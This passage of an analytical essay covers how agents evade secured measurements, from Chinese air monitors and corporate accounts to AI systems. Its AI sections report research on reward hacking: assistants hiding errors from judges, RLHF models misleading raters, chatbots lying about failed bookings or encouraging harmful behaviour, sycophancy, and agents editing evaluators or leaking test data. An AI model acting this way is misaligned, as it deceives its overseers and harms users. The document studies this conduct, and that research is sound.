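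After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its monitors fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates of pollution within 10 kilometres of each station did not change significantly. Fisman and colleagues infer an unspoken exchange in which the city gives the firm business and the firm helps the city look clean.

A seal on a monitor depends on the people who hold the keys. The reform replaced officials who wanted low readings with firms that had no such interest until they signed contracts with the cities. It is less clear what happened at the stations afterwards. The monitors transmitted automatically, so Fisman and colleagues think it unlikely that anybody altered the data directly, and they mention spraying water as a widely suspected method. Rain normally lowers the readings by washing particles out of the air, but it lowered them by less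 after a city had signed a contract with its monitoring firm. This gives some indirect support for spraying, since rain would have less effect if somebody was already wetting the air on dry days.

If the operators only ignored a city truck spraying the street, the method was still upstream action, but if they let somebody block the inlet or switch off the instrument, it was channel tampering. In the first case, the corrupted guard would have made the truck easier to use, the opposite of the fence's effect in the cost model.

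A criminal case from the city of Linfen shows that the second kind happened too. Yang, who was also first author of the study of clean-up near monitors, describes in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026) how people there blocked sampling inlets, sprayed water on sensors, pointed electric fans at the sampling ports and switched equipment off at night. These tricks reduced the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. Police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the outside firm, and a former director of the bureau went to prison for two years.

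Yang doubts that the statistical evidence proves collusion across the country. A city may pick the firm that already looks after the national monitors to run its local ones because that is convenient and perhaps cheaper. The local contracts were also small, and a firm that colluded risked losing its much larger business with the central government.

Yang's other main objection is to the satellite benchmark. Suppose a city moves a polluting workshop from 2 kilometres to 7 kilometres from the monitor. The monitor correctly records cleaner air, but the satellite average for a 10-kilometre radius stays the same. In the data, this looks exactly like manipulation, although the city has acted upstream and left the channel intact. The satellite comparison can therefore show that the monitor's reports diverge from the wider air quality, but not whether the channel is at fault. Fisman and colleagues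 obtained similar results with a finer-resolution satellite product, but Yang would like the comparison made at several distances from the station.

The effects on inspections are also weaker than they first appear. Fisman and colleagues report that penalties for air pollution fell near the monitors after a contract, relative to more distant areas, but most of this relative decline came from extra penalties in the distant areas. In their basic estimate, the quarterly probability of a penalty rose by 1.8 percentage points for factories 30 to 45 kilometres from a monitor. The change for factories within 15 kilometres was 2.2 points lower, which amounts to a drop of only about 0.4 points.

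The study also does not show that the reform did more harm than good. In an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and colleagues (2025) state that they cannot isolate the reform's overall effect on pollution, because pollution was falling everywhere. They estimate there that about 13 per cent of cities signed contracts with their own monitoring firms, and that this lowered reported fine particles in those cities by about 6.1 per cent. Averaged over all cities, that is 0.8 per cent, about a fifth of the 4.2 per cent fall in the national figures over the year they examined. Yang adds that even a captured monitor may be an improvement, because a city bureau could once tamper with its own station for free and now has to pay a firm by giving it a real contract.

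### Monitors that led to real enforcement

The third wave of the programme gave 177 smaller cities their first monitors, 552 in all, which began reporting in January 2015. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that these monitors led cities to enforce pollution rules more strictly and reduced pollution. They matched about 55,000 enforcement records with factory locations and compared factories near a monitor with others farther away in the same city.

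In the 2020 version of their paper, Axbard and Deng estimate that a monitor within 10 kilometres raised a factory's yearly chance of a penalty for air pollution by 0.78 percentage points, or 60 per cent of the average. The penalties were substantial, such as fines or orders to suspend production, and the worst polluters received the strictest. Enforcement near monitors was also heavier in dry years, when there was more pollution. In *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, La Nauze and Tan (2024) reproduced the published result, an increase of 0.33 points on an average of 0.46, and found it robust.

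Extra penalties near a monitor could clean only the air around its inlet, so Axbard and Deng also measured pollution over entire cities by satellite. The government had used cutoffs in population and built-up area to decide how many monitors each city received, so cities of nearly the same size could receive different numbers. Using these differences, Axbard and Deng estimated that an additional monitor increased enforcement by about 20 per cent and reduced pollution across the city by about 3 per cent. Officials with good promotion prospects accounted for the effect, so the same incentive that leads some cities to game the monitors led others to reduce pollution.

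This finding is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues because the two studies examined different changes. Most cities in the first two waves already had monitors and lost the ability to edit the figures. The 177 cities had no earlier measuring channel to secure, and the government could monitor more of some than of others. In the model's terms, a second or third monitor makes spraying less rewarding, because a truck at one inlet then improves only one of the readings in the average. It also makes Q track the air in the rest of the city more closely.

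The transfer to outside operators does provide evidence about sealing, and here Axbard and Deng are more optimistic than Fisman and colleagues. After the transfer, the monitors' readings followed the satellite data more closely, and an additional monitor had a larger effect on both enforcement and pollution. Axbard and Deng treat this result cautiously because it needs strong assumptions. But both accounts can be true, because taking the stations away from the cities may have improved the data on average while a minority of cities regained access.

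China's experience supports a modest version of the displacement claim. Sealing the reports removed a very large falsification, but cities then cleaned selectively near their monitors, and this selective cleaning was greater in cities with a record of falsifying. None of the studies finds that residents had worse air than before the seal, and residents of the smaller cities got cleaner air.

### Water tankers in Delhi

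In October 2025, a year before the accusation against Delhi's authorities mentioned earlier, reporters from the Indian news site Newslaundry visited a monitoring station at Jahangirpuri, one of the city's 13 official pollution hotspots. *Delhi AQI 'fraud'* describes public tankers spraying water around the station. A driver said that the public works department had assigned him there, that he sprayed near the monitor twice a day, and that three or four other tankers also came daily. The roads nearby were full of dust and rubble, and the owner of a nearby food stall said he had never seen a tanker near his shop.

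At another station, Anand Vihar, the ground was wet but the trucks had gone. A driver there said they had been told to stay away after a video of the spraying went viral.

The drivers' accounts are better evidence than a rival politician's word because they describe the drivers' own instructions, but they do not establish why somebody gave those instructions. Delhi's plan for the hotspots included sprinkling to settle dust, and a monitor at a hotspot is an obvious place to start. The minister's office did not answer Newslaundry's questions, and the article contains no readings from before and after a spraying. Nothing in the article suggests that Delhi had recently secured its data and turned to spraying for that reason, so this is not a case of displacement. It does show how easy and ordinary an upstream action can look.

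### Company accounts after Sarbanes-Oxley

A company's reported profit also passes through a channel. The measured quantity Q is what the company did during the year, such as its sales, production and spending. Accountants turn this into a profit figure, and investors and the board reward managers based on it. For most shareholders, the goal G is the company's long-run value.

Managers can raise earnings by adjusting the books. Accounts contain many estimates, called accruals, for money the company has earned or owes but that has not yet changed hands. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million and it expects never to receive 5 per cent of that, so it records an expense of $500,000. If the finance director lowers the estimate to 3 per cent, this year's profit rises by $200,000, although nothing about the business has changed. Lowering the estimate without believing the new figure is channel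 tampering, even if the accounting rules allow it.

Managers can also change the business. They can cut research, offer discounts in December that bring forward sales from January, or produce more than they can sell. Overproduction raises profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over all the units it makes. Suppose the fixed costs are $1 million and the company sells 10,000 units. If it makes exactly 10,000, the full $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 20,000, half of that cost is assigned to the unsold goods, and this year's profit rises by $500,000, less the cost of storing them. The accounts are accurate, but the company has made 10,000 units it can't sell. All three tactics are examples of upstream action, and researchers call them real earnings management.

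In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the United States Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It required chief executives to certify their accounts, increased the penalties for fraud and set up a board to inspect auditors. This made tampering with accounts riskier but not impossible. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that the adjustment of accruals increased steadily from 1987 until the act and then declined, while real earnings management declined before the act and increased after it. Companies that only just met an important earnings benchmark also switched from adjusting accruals to real earnings management.

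That is the pattern displacement would produce, but the act applied to nearly all large listed companies at once, which left no good comparison group. The scandals, the end of the technology boom and greater public suspicion also came at about the same time, and any of them could have made managers more careful with their books.

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, tested for substitution without relying only on the timing of the act. A manager has to cut research or overproduce before the year ends, but can still adjust the accruals afterwards, while the accountants are preparing the figures. Zang found that managers adjusted the accruals less when their real measures had a larger effect than expected, as they would if the two methods were substitutes. Companies also relied more on real measures when adjusting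 the books was harder, for instance because earlier adjustments had left little room for more.

Executives described the same preference in a survey of about 400 of them, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005). About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value. Far fewer admitted that they would use accounting adjustments, but so soon after the Enron scandal, few finance directors would have wanted to tell a researcher that they manipulated the accounts.

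The dispute is mainly about measurement, because nobody can observe real earnings management directly. Researchers predict what a company should have spent and produced, given its sales and industry, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual figures as manipulation. But a company may spend little on research because of its strategy. Srivastava (2019), in *Improving the Measures of Real Earnings Management*, argued that the standard measures mistake such ordinary differences between competitors for manipulation. If so, average measured manipulation can rise as the mix of listed companies changes, even if managers' behaviour does not.

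*Measuring Real Activity Management* (Cohen, Pandit and colleagues, 2020) found that the usual measures often raise false alarms too frequently, and that comparing each company with another of similar performance worked better. Cohen also led the 2008 study, which used such measures to report the shift. These criticisms make the size of the shift, and perhaps its existence, less certain than the 2008 results suggested, though they do not show that managers stayed with their old methods after 2002.

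Brokerage mergers offer a cleaner test, in which scrutiny falls instead of rising. When two brokerage firms merge, they often dismiss one of the analysts who covered the same company, for reasons unrelated to that company. Irani and Oesch (2016), in *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management*, found that managers who lost an analyst this way did less real earnings management and, with fewer people reading the accounts, went back to manipulating accruals more. But losing an analyst also relieves some of the pressure to meet forecasts, and the study measures real manipulation only indirectly.

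The accounting evidence for substitution between the two methods is stronger than the evidence for the effect of any particular law. It also suggests why displacement could do more harm here than in the air-monitoring cases. A false estimate of bad debts misleads shareholders but leaves the company's operations intact, while cancelling a research project may reduce the company's value. In that case the harm h is well above zero, and shareholders may prefer a manager who misstates an estimate to one who cuts research.

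### A nuclear test in a large cavity

A state could exploit the gap in Simmons's scheme for treaty data by muffling a nuclear explosion. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how in 1959, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a test ban. The method is called decoupling because it reduces the force that the explosion transmits to the surrounding rock.

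A bomb that explodes in a tightly filled hole melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outwards. That push sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large cavity, the hot gas first expands into the empty space, and the pressure on the walls is then roughly proportional to the energy of the explosion divided by the volume of the cavity. If the pressure is low enough, the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, and the wave is much weaker.

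The decoupling factor measures the effect:

decoupling factor = (signal from a tightly packed explosion) / (signal from the same explosion in a cavity)

Latter's group calculated that setting off a bomb in a cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor as high as 300. The United States tested the idea in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 a tightly packed explosion called Salmon, equivalent to 5,300 tons of TNT, left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. Two years later the Sterling test set off a bomb equivalent to 380 tons inside it. Allowing for the difference in size, the seismic signal was weaker by a factor of about 70. Distant instruments recorded a signal like that of a packed explosion of five or six tons.

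Seismologists measure magnitude on a logarithmic scale, so a 70-fold reduction in the signal lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.8. A packed explosion of one kiloton (1,000 tons) in hard rock has a magnitude of roughly 4 to 4.5, which monitoring networks detect easily. If fully decoupled, the same explosion would have a magnitude of about 2.5, similar to that of the many small earthquakes and mining blasts that occur every day.

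The international monitoring network's second check, comparing stations, would not expose the trick, because the wave is weak everywhere and all the records agree. The only gap is between the goal, that nobody tests a bomb, and Q, the movement of the ground under the instruments.

Making a large enough cavity is difficult, because its volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion to keep the pressure down. In deep salt, one kiloton needs a radius of about 25 metres, which means removing some 65,000 cubic metres of salt, and eight kilotons need a radius of 50 metres. Engineers can dissolve the salt with water, but they would have to dispose of several times the salt's volume in brine without attracting attention. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of eight to ten kilotons in a cavity left by an earlier test, but the cavity was too small for a bomb of that size, and the signal was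 only partly decoupled.

A state new to nuclear weapons would also have trouble predicting the size of its explosion. If the bomb is stronger than planned, it damages the walls and the signal grows. Radioactive gas can leak through cracks and reach air-sampling sensors. Decoupling works less well at high frequencies, which nearby stations can pick up. Given these obstacles, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) that a state could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

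No state is known to have used a cavity to hide a test from a monitoring network. The American and Soviet explosions were experiments, and Latter's group proposed the method before anyone had built a system for signing seismic data. Decoupling is therefore not evidence that authentication drives states to build cavities. Decoupling resembles the version of the model city in which even the first unit of spraying is expensive. A state that wants to test a large weapon gains little from trying, but the cost is much lower for a state that needs only a very small explosion and already has a suitable salt cavity.

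## When people's judgements are the measurement

The measurements in the cases so far came from instruments and ledgers. Often they come from people instead, as when an inspector grades a restaurant or an examiner marks an essay. Companies that build chatbots also use people's judgements, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a language model's answers, and the company trains a reward model to predict their judgements. It then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

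An air monitor turns the same air into nearly the same number every time. A person's judgement, M, depends on the judge as well as on what the judge gets to see, Q:

M = J(Q, b, w)

Here b stands for what the judge believes and w for what the judge wants. Suppose an inspector finds a spotless kitchen. The inspector will give it a lower grade if they believe somebody warned the owner than if they think it always looks like that, and a higher grade if they hope for free dinners.

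If the inspector signs the grade on a tamper-proof tablet, the signature proves that the inspector gave that grade. The inspector may still have skipped the cellar, not known what to look for, or accepted the dinners.

### Payments that the account holder really authorized

Banks have a lot of experience with signed judgements. Since 2020, European rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. A thief with only a stolen card number usually cannot do this. But a fraudster can phone the account holder, posing as the bank's security department, and persuade them to move their savings to a "safe" account. The account holder then passes every check, because the order really is theirs.

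The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank publish joint figures on payment fraud. According to the EBA (2025), the total value of this fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while the rate stayed at about 0.002 per cent of the value of all transactions. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) attributes €2.5 billion of the 2024 total to credit transfers, €1.3 billion to cards and the rest to other kinds of payment.

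In most fraudulent card payments, criminals issued the order themselves, typically with stolen details, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). In credit transfers, the main method in nearly every country was manipulating the payer. This accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers, or at least €1.25 billion, and its share rose sharply between 2023 and 2024.

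The two authorities conclude that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. That conclusion and the rise in manipulation are consistent with displacement. But the figures in ECB (2025) start in 2022, two years after the requirement, so they don't show what fraud looked like before it. Fraudsters may also have had other reasons to start phoning people.

### Three routes to a better rating

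An agent that cannot alter a recorded rating can still change what the judge sees, believes or wants. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain the incentive with a causal diagram in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. Judges must observe an agent's behaviour to rate it, and observing it may change their preferences. The diagram therefore has a path from the behaviour through the judge's preferences to the rating, and an agent trained to get good ratings can gain by influencing those preferences.

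A restaurant that cleans only the rooms on the inspector's route controls what the inspector sees. A software assistant that keeps errors out of its log does the same to whoever judges its work. If the assistant edits the log after the computer has written it, that is channel tampering, and a sealed log would prevent it. But if the assistant runs its commands in a mode that produces no error messages, it has acted upstream of the log. A seal can't detect this because the log is still a true copy of everything the computer wrote to it.

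The second route changes what the judge believes. The judge has taken the instrument's place, but unlike a monitor, a judge must be open to argument to be useful. A good examiner, for example, raises a mark when a student shows that the answer was right. Whether changing the judge's beliefs counts as interference therefore depends on how it is done.

Bribes and threats influence what the judge wants. So do favours, such as the contracts that Chinese cities gave to the firms running their monitors. Most people would call a bribed inspector corrupt, even though the signature on the grade is valid. A chatbot that gradually gives its users a taste for flattery is harder to classify, because the users then sincerely prefer the flattering answers.

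A seal on the record stops only one of these, the edited log. Calling any of the others tampering requires a standard for what an intact judge is, and so for which kinds of influence are legitimate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives a common standard, under which persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, where "covert" includes appeals to a person's biases and emotions.

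A reader of their essay objected that "covert" has no objective meaning, because anything might appeal to the biases of the wrong person. One reply was that a system trained to influence people by any means has no reason to avoid covert ones, and may use them if they are the easiest. That explains why the danger exists, but it gives no way to tell covert influence from other kinds.

One practical test is to tell people about the influence and see whether it still works. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It reduced belief by 9.1 points when it had announced that it would try to persuade them, not detectably less than without the announcement. It reduced belief by 11.6 points when it was not told to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect was much weaker only when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned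 argument.

The result was different for political opinions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy questions, chosen because chatbots had previously been especially persuasive on them. Some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and read its exact instructions. This made the chatbot less persuasive by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 questions.

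By this test, the conspiracy conversations look legitimate, while some of the political persuasion depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was doing. But the test can also wrongly reject a sound argument, since people may dismiss a good reason once they learn that somebody told the speaker to give it.

A principal who relies on ratings may prefer to ask whether the influence brings M closer to G. This standard can also conflict with ordinary ideas of legitimacy. If a student whose correct answer was marked wrong bribed the examiner to fix it, the bribe would meet the standard because it made the mark more accurate. Applying the standard also requires knowing G, which the judge was supposed to find out, but the standard is precise enough to use in mathematics.

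### A judge who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that knows more about its work than its judge does. In the notation used here, G is the true value of what the agent did. The judge sees only part of what the agent did, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and uses that belief to produce M, an estimate of the value. With enough of these judgements, RLHF favours whichever agent has the highest average M. Nobody alters the judgements in this model, so the channel is tamper-proof.

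The judge overestimates the work by M − G when M is higher, and underestimates it by G − M when M is lower. On average, therefore,

M = G + overestimate − underestimate

The ideal agent is the one with the highest average G. If the agent that training favours is best only by M, and the ideal agent is best only by G, then the trained agent has a higher M and a lower G than the ideal one. By the equation, the trained agent must then have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

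In the first outcome, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the agent more than they would an ideal agent, and the agent looks better than the ideal one. In the second, which they call overjustification, the judge underestimates the agent less than they would the ideal one, but the agent does worse work. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur if the same events always look the same to the judge.

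Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student instead spends the whole hour going through the work in detail, the advisor is better informed, but the meeting leaves no time to plan.

Their main example is an assistant that has installed a graphics driver and may try to install CUDA, a program that needs the driver. It can try openly, try with error messages switched off, or stop. The judge reads the log. Let p be the judge's suspicion, the probability the judge gives to a hidden failure when the log contains nothing about CUDA.

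| What happens | True value (G) | What the log shows about CUDA | Judge's estimate (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | 11 | Success | 11 |
| It fails openly | −4 | An error | −4 |
| It fails with errors switched off | −5 | Nothing | 1 − 6p |
| The assistant stops after the driver | 1 | Nothing | 1 − 6p |

A hidden failure is worth 1 less than an open one because the judge dislikes concealment. Lang and colleagues let this penalty vary. When the log shows nothing, the judge averages the last two true values, which gives (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5), or 1 − 6p. Hiding a failure therefore earns a better rating than admitting it whenever p is below 5/6.

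Suppose the installation works half the time and p is 0.5. Trying openly is worth 3.5 on average, and the judge rates it at 3.5. Trying with errors switched off is worth only 3 on average, but the judge rates it at 4.5 because each failure looks as if the assistant may simply have stopped. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious judge prevents this but can cause the opposite problem. At p = 0.9, a log with nothing about CUDA gets −4.4, so the assistant no longer gains by hiding a failure. But suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant ought to stop. Stopping also leaves nothing about CUDA in the log and gets −4.4, while trying openly gets an average of −2.5. The assistant therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing, which is overjustification. With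 odds this poor, no level of suspicion gets the assistant to stop, because a judge trusting enough to score stopping above an open attempt would score a hidden attempt even higher on average.

The gap would vanish on average if the judge knew exactly how the assistant behaves, including how often it hides errors, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also gave the training program a correct model of the judge's beliefs. In three of four simulated cases, this led to the best action where ordinary RLHF had not, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the ratings cannot show whether the judge values the two kinds of installation equally.

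### Models that learned to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this kind of failure with human judges. They used models of about seven billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The team hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, and the students could run their own tests.

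For the reading questions, the team trained one version of the model with a general reward model, itself trained on the public's preferences between chatbot answers, and another with a reward model specific to the task. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people tend to check programs with a few simple tests. In all three setups, RLHF raised the judges' approval but hardly changed how often the models were right.

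| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges made more mistakes after RLHF even though they were still trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. The trained reading model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong conclusions. Incorrect programs became harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote.

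*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models scored answers about a story without access to the story. The software also cut the passages given to the language model so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and a model that cannot find the right answer can improve its score only by sounding right.

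They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, with no sign that the model was gaming its reward. They did not rerun the other two setups or the tests with human judges. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that the programming model was limited to very short answers, which may have encouraged the dense code that the judges found hard to read.

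The human judges in Wen and colleagues' study had the passages, and the trained models still fooled them more often. That result stands despite the criticism. But the judge used for training saw almost none of the evidence, which is an extreme case of what Lang and colleagues describe, so the result is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

### Training on users' approval

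Companies can also train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. These ratings are free, but a user knows less than a trained judge about what a good answer looks like, and the chatbot has more information about the user than it would about a judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this kind of training. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings: conversations resembling therapy, booking travel, advice about risky actions, and politics.

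When a booking failed, the user could not see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them in harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

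In such cases the chatbot can find the judges who already reward bad answers, much as a city can put its monitor at the cleanest of 20 sites. It does not have to change what anyone believes or wants. Williams and colleagues point out that hired raters are safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

The countermeasures worked only partly. When the team had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. When 2 per cent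 of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no differently on those tests from the original model.

The team simulated all the users and designed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful answers. The experiment shows how training exploits such users if they exist, but it does not show how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough.

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal,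 which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April, saw by 27 April that something was wrong, and began to withdraw the update the next day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

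The thumbs-up ratings were genuine, so signing each one would have changed nothing. The trial was also a weak check, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval used in training. OpenAI did not publish the size of the effect or say how much of it came from the ratings, so the episode is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice than of its size.

### How persuasive current systems are

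Newer models are much better than these at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

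The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they earned bonuses for persuading people. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

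The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A judge with three minutes to check an answer would struggle to assess so much material. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them.

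Persuasion is much weaker when people haven't agreed to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The secret campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

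They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared outside them.

This is less reassuring when the audience is rating the AI system's work. Voters can ignore a chatbot's politics, but someone hired to rate a system's work has to read what it wrote, often including its own account of how well it did. What the rater reads always bears on the rating. But both persuasion experiments measured political opinions. A trained auditor who expects to be misled and can check the work independently may be harder to persuade, and neither experiment tested this.

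### Preferences that the agent can change

An agent can shape judges' ratings by changing what they want, even if the judges see everything and believe only true things. The same problem then affects G, because the goal is often to give people what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of an AI agent to cases where the agent's actions can change a person's preferences. The standard model has one reward function, which gives each event a fixed value. The extended model has a separate reward function for each set of preferences the person might have, so the same event can be good by one function and bad by another.

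For example, suppose a news app can spend a year showing a reader either long reports or clips designed to cause outrage. The reader now prefers reports, but a year of clips would change that. The values are invented:

| What the app shows | Value by the reader's present preferences | Value by the preferences that clips would create |
|---|---|---|
| A year of long reports | 7 | 2 |
| A year of clips | 3 | 9 |

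If the reader rates the app at the end of the year, it gets a 7 if it showed reports, which the reader still likes, and a 9 if it showed clips, which the reader has by then come to like. An app trained on that rating will choose the clips. The reader may know exactly what the app did and sincerely approve of it.

The app could be judged by the reader's present preferences, which favour reports by 7 to 3, but the same rule would rule out much of education. The same numbers could describe a child who would rather play outside than practise the piano, but who loves the piano after a year of lessons. Judging by the child's present preferences would rule out the lessons. A stricter rule would allow a change only if it is an improvement by both present and later preferences. That rule would block both the clips and the lessons, because in each case the two sets of preferences conflict.

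Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the agent should aim for. They find that each may fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful. They say such trade-offs seem unavoidable.

Ward and colleagues discuss two ways of restraining an agent without first settling which preferences are right. The designer can penalize the agent for changing the user's preferences from what they would have been without it, but this gives the agent a reason to keep users as they were, and it may prevent them from developing new interests. Alternatively, the designer can calculate the agent's reward as if its actions had no effect on the user's preferences. Some approval-based training methods similarly try to remove the agent's reason to influence its judges. A news app built this way would not try to create or prevent a taste for outrage, so if readers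 began to like the clips anyway, the app could go on feeding that taste.

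## AI agents scored by a locked evaluator

Many AI agents are scored automatically, without a human judge. A coding agent, for instance, is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, and a set of tests checks the program it produces. The tests are often ordinary files in the agent's working folder, so the agent can rewrite the code that scores its work. Researchers can lock that code and rerun the same agent on the same task. Nobody could rerun Xi'an with and without automated monitors, so these experiments are a cleaner test of tamper-proofing, at least for the agents tested.

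### Two ways to cheat on a machine-learning task

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve programs that train classifiers, which sort examples into categories. One classifier predicted credit risk, one recognized objects in small photographs, and one labeled sentences as positive or negative. A classifier learns from a training set and is scored on a separate test set that it should not have seen.

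The agents could cheat in two ways. They could edit the script that computes or reports the score, which is channel tampering, or they could make the training program read the test data, which is called leakage. Leakage is an upstream action because the classifier does perform well on the test set (Q) and an intact script reports this correctly. But the score no longer indicates how well the classifier would do on new examples (G).

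To lock the evaluator, Atinafu and Cohen computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the agent's folder, so that edits to the agent's own copy had no effect. To block leakage, they made any attempt to read the test data during training fail with an error. The four combinations gave these results:

| Evaluator | Test data | Scripted attacks that succeeded | Unscripted episodes compromised |
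|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | Readable | 100% | 50% |
| Locked | Readable | 100% | 0% |
| Editable | Blocked | 100% | 50% |
| Locked | Blocked | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks tried both methods every time, to find out what a determined cheat could do. Atinafu and Cohen ran 120 of them in each regime for each of two language models. When they closed only one weakness, the attack always got through the other. In the second row, the locked script computed every score correctly, yet every attack had read the test data. (An attack counts as successful if the read goes through, so the figure doesn't show how much the scores rose.)

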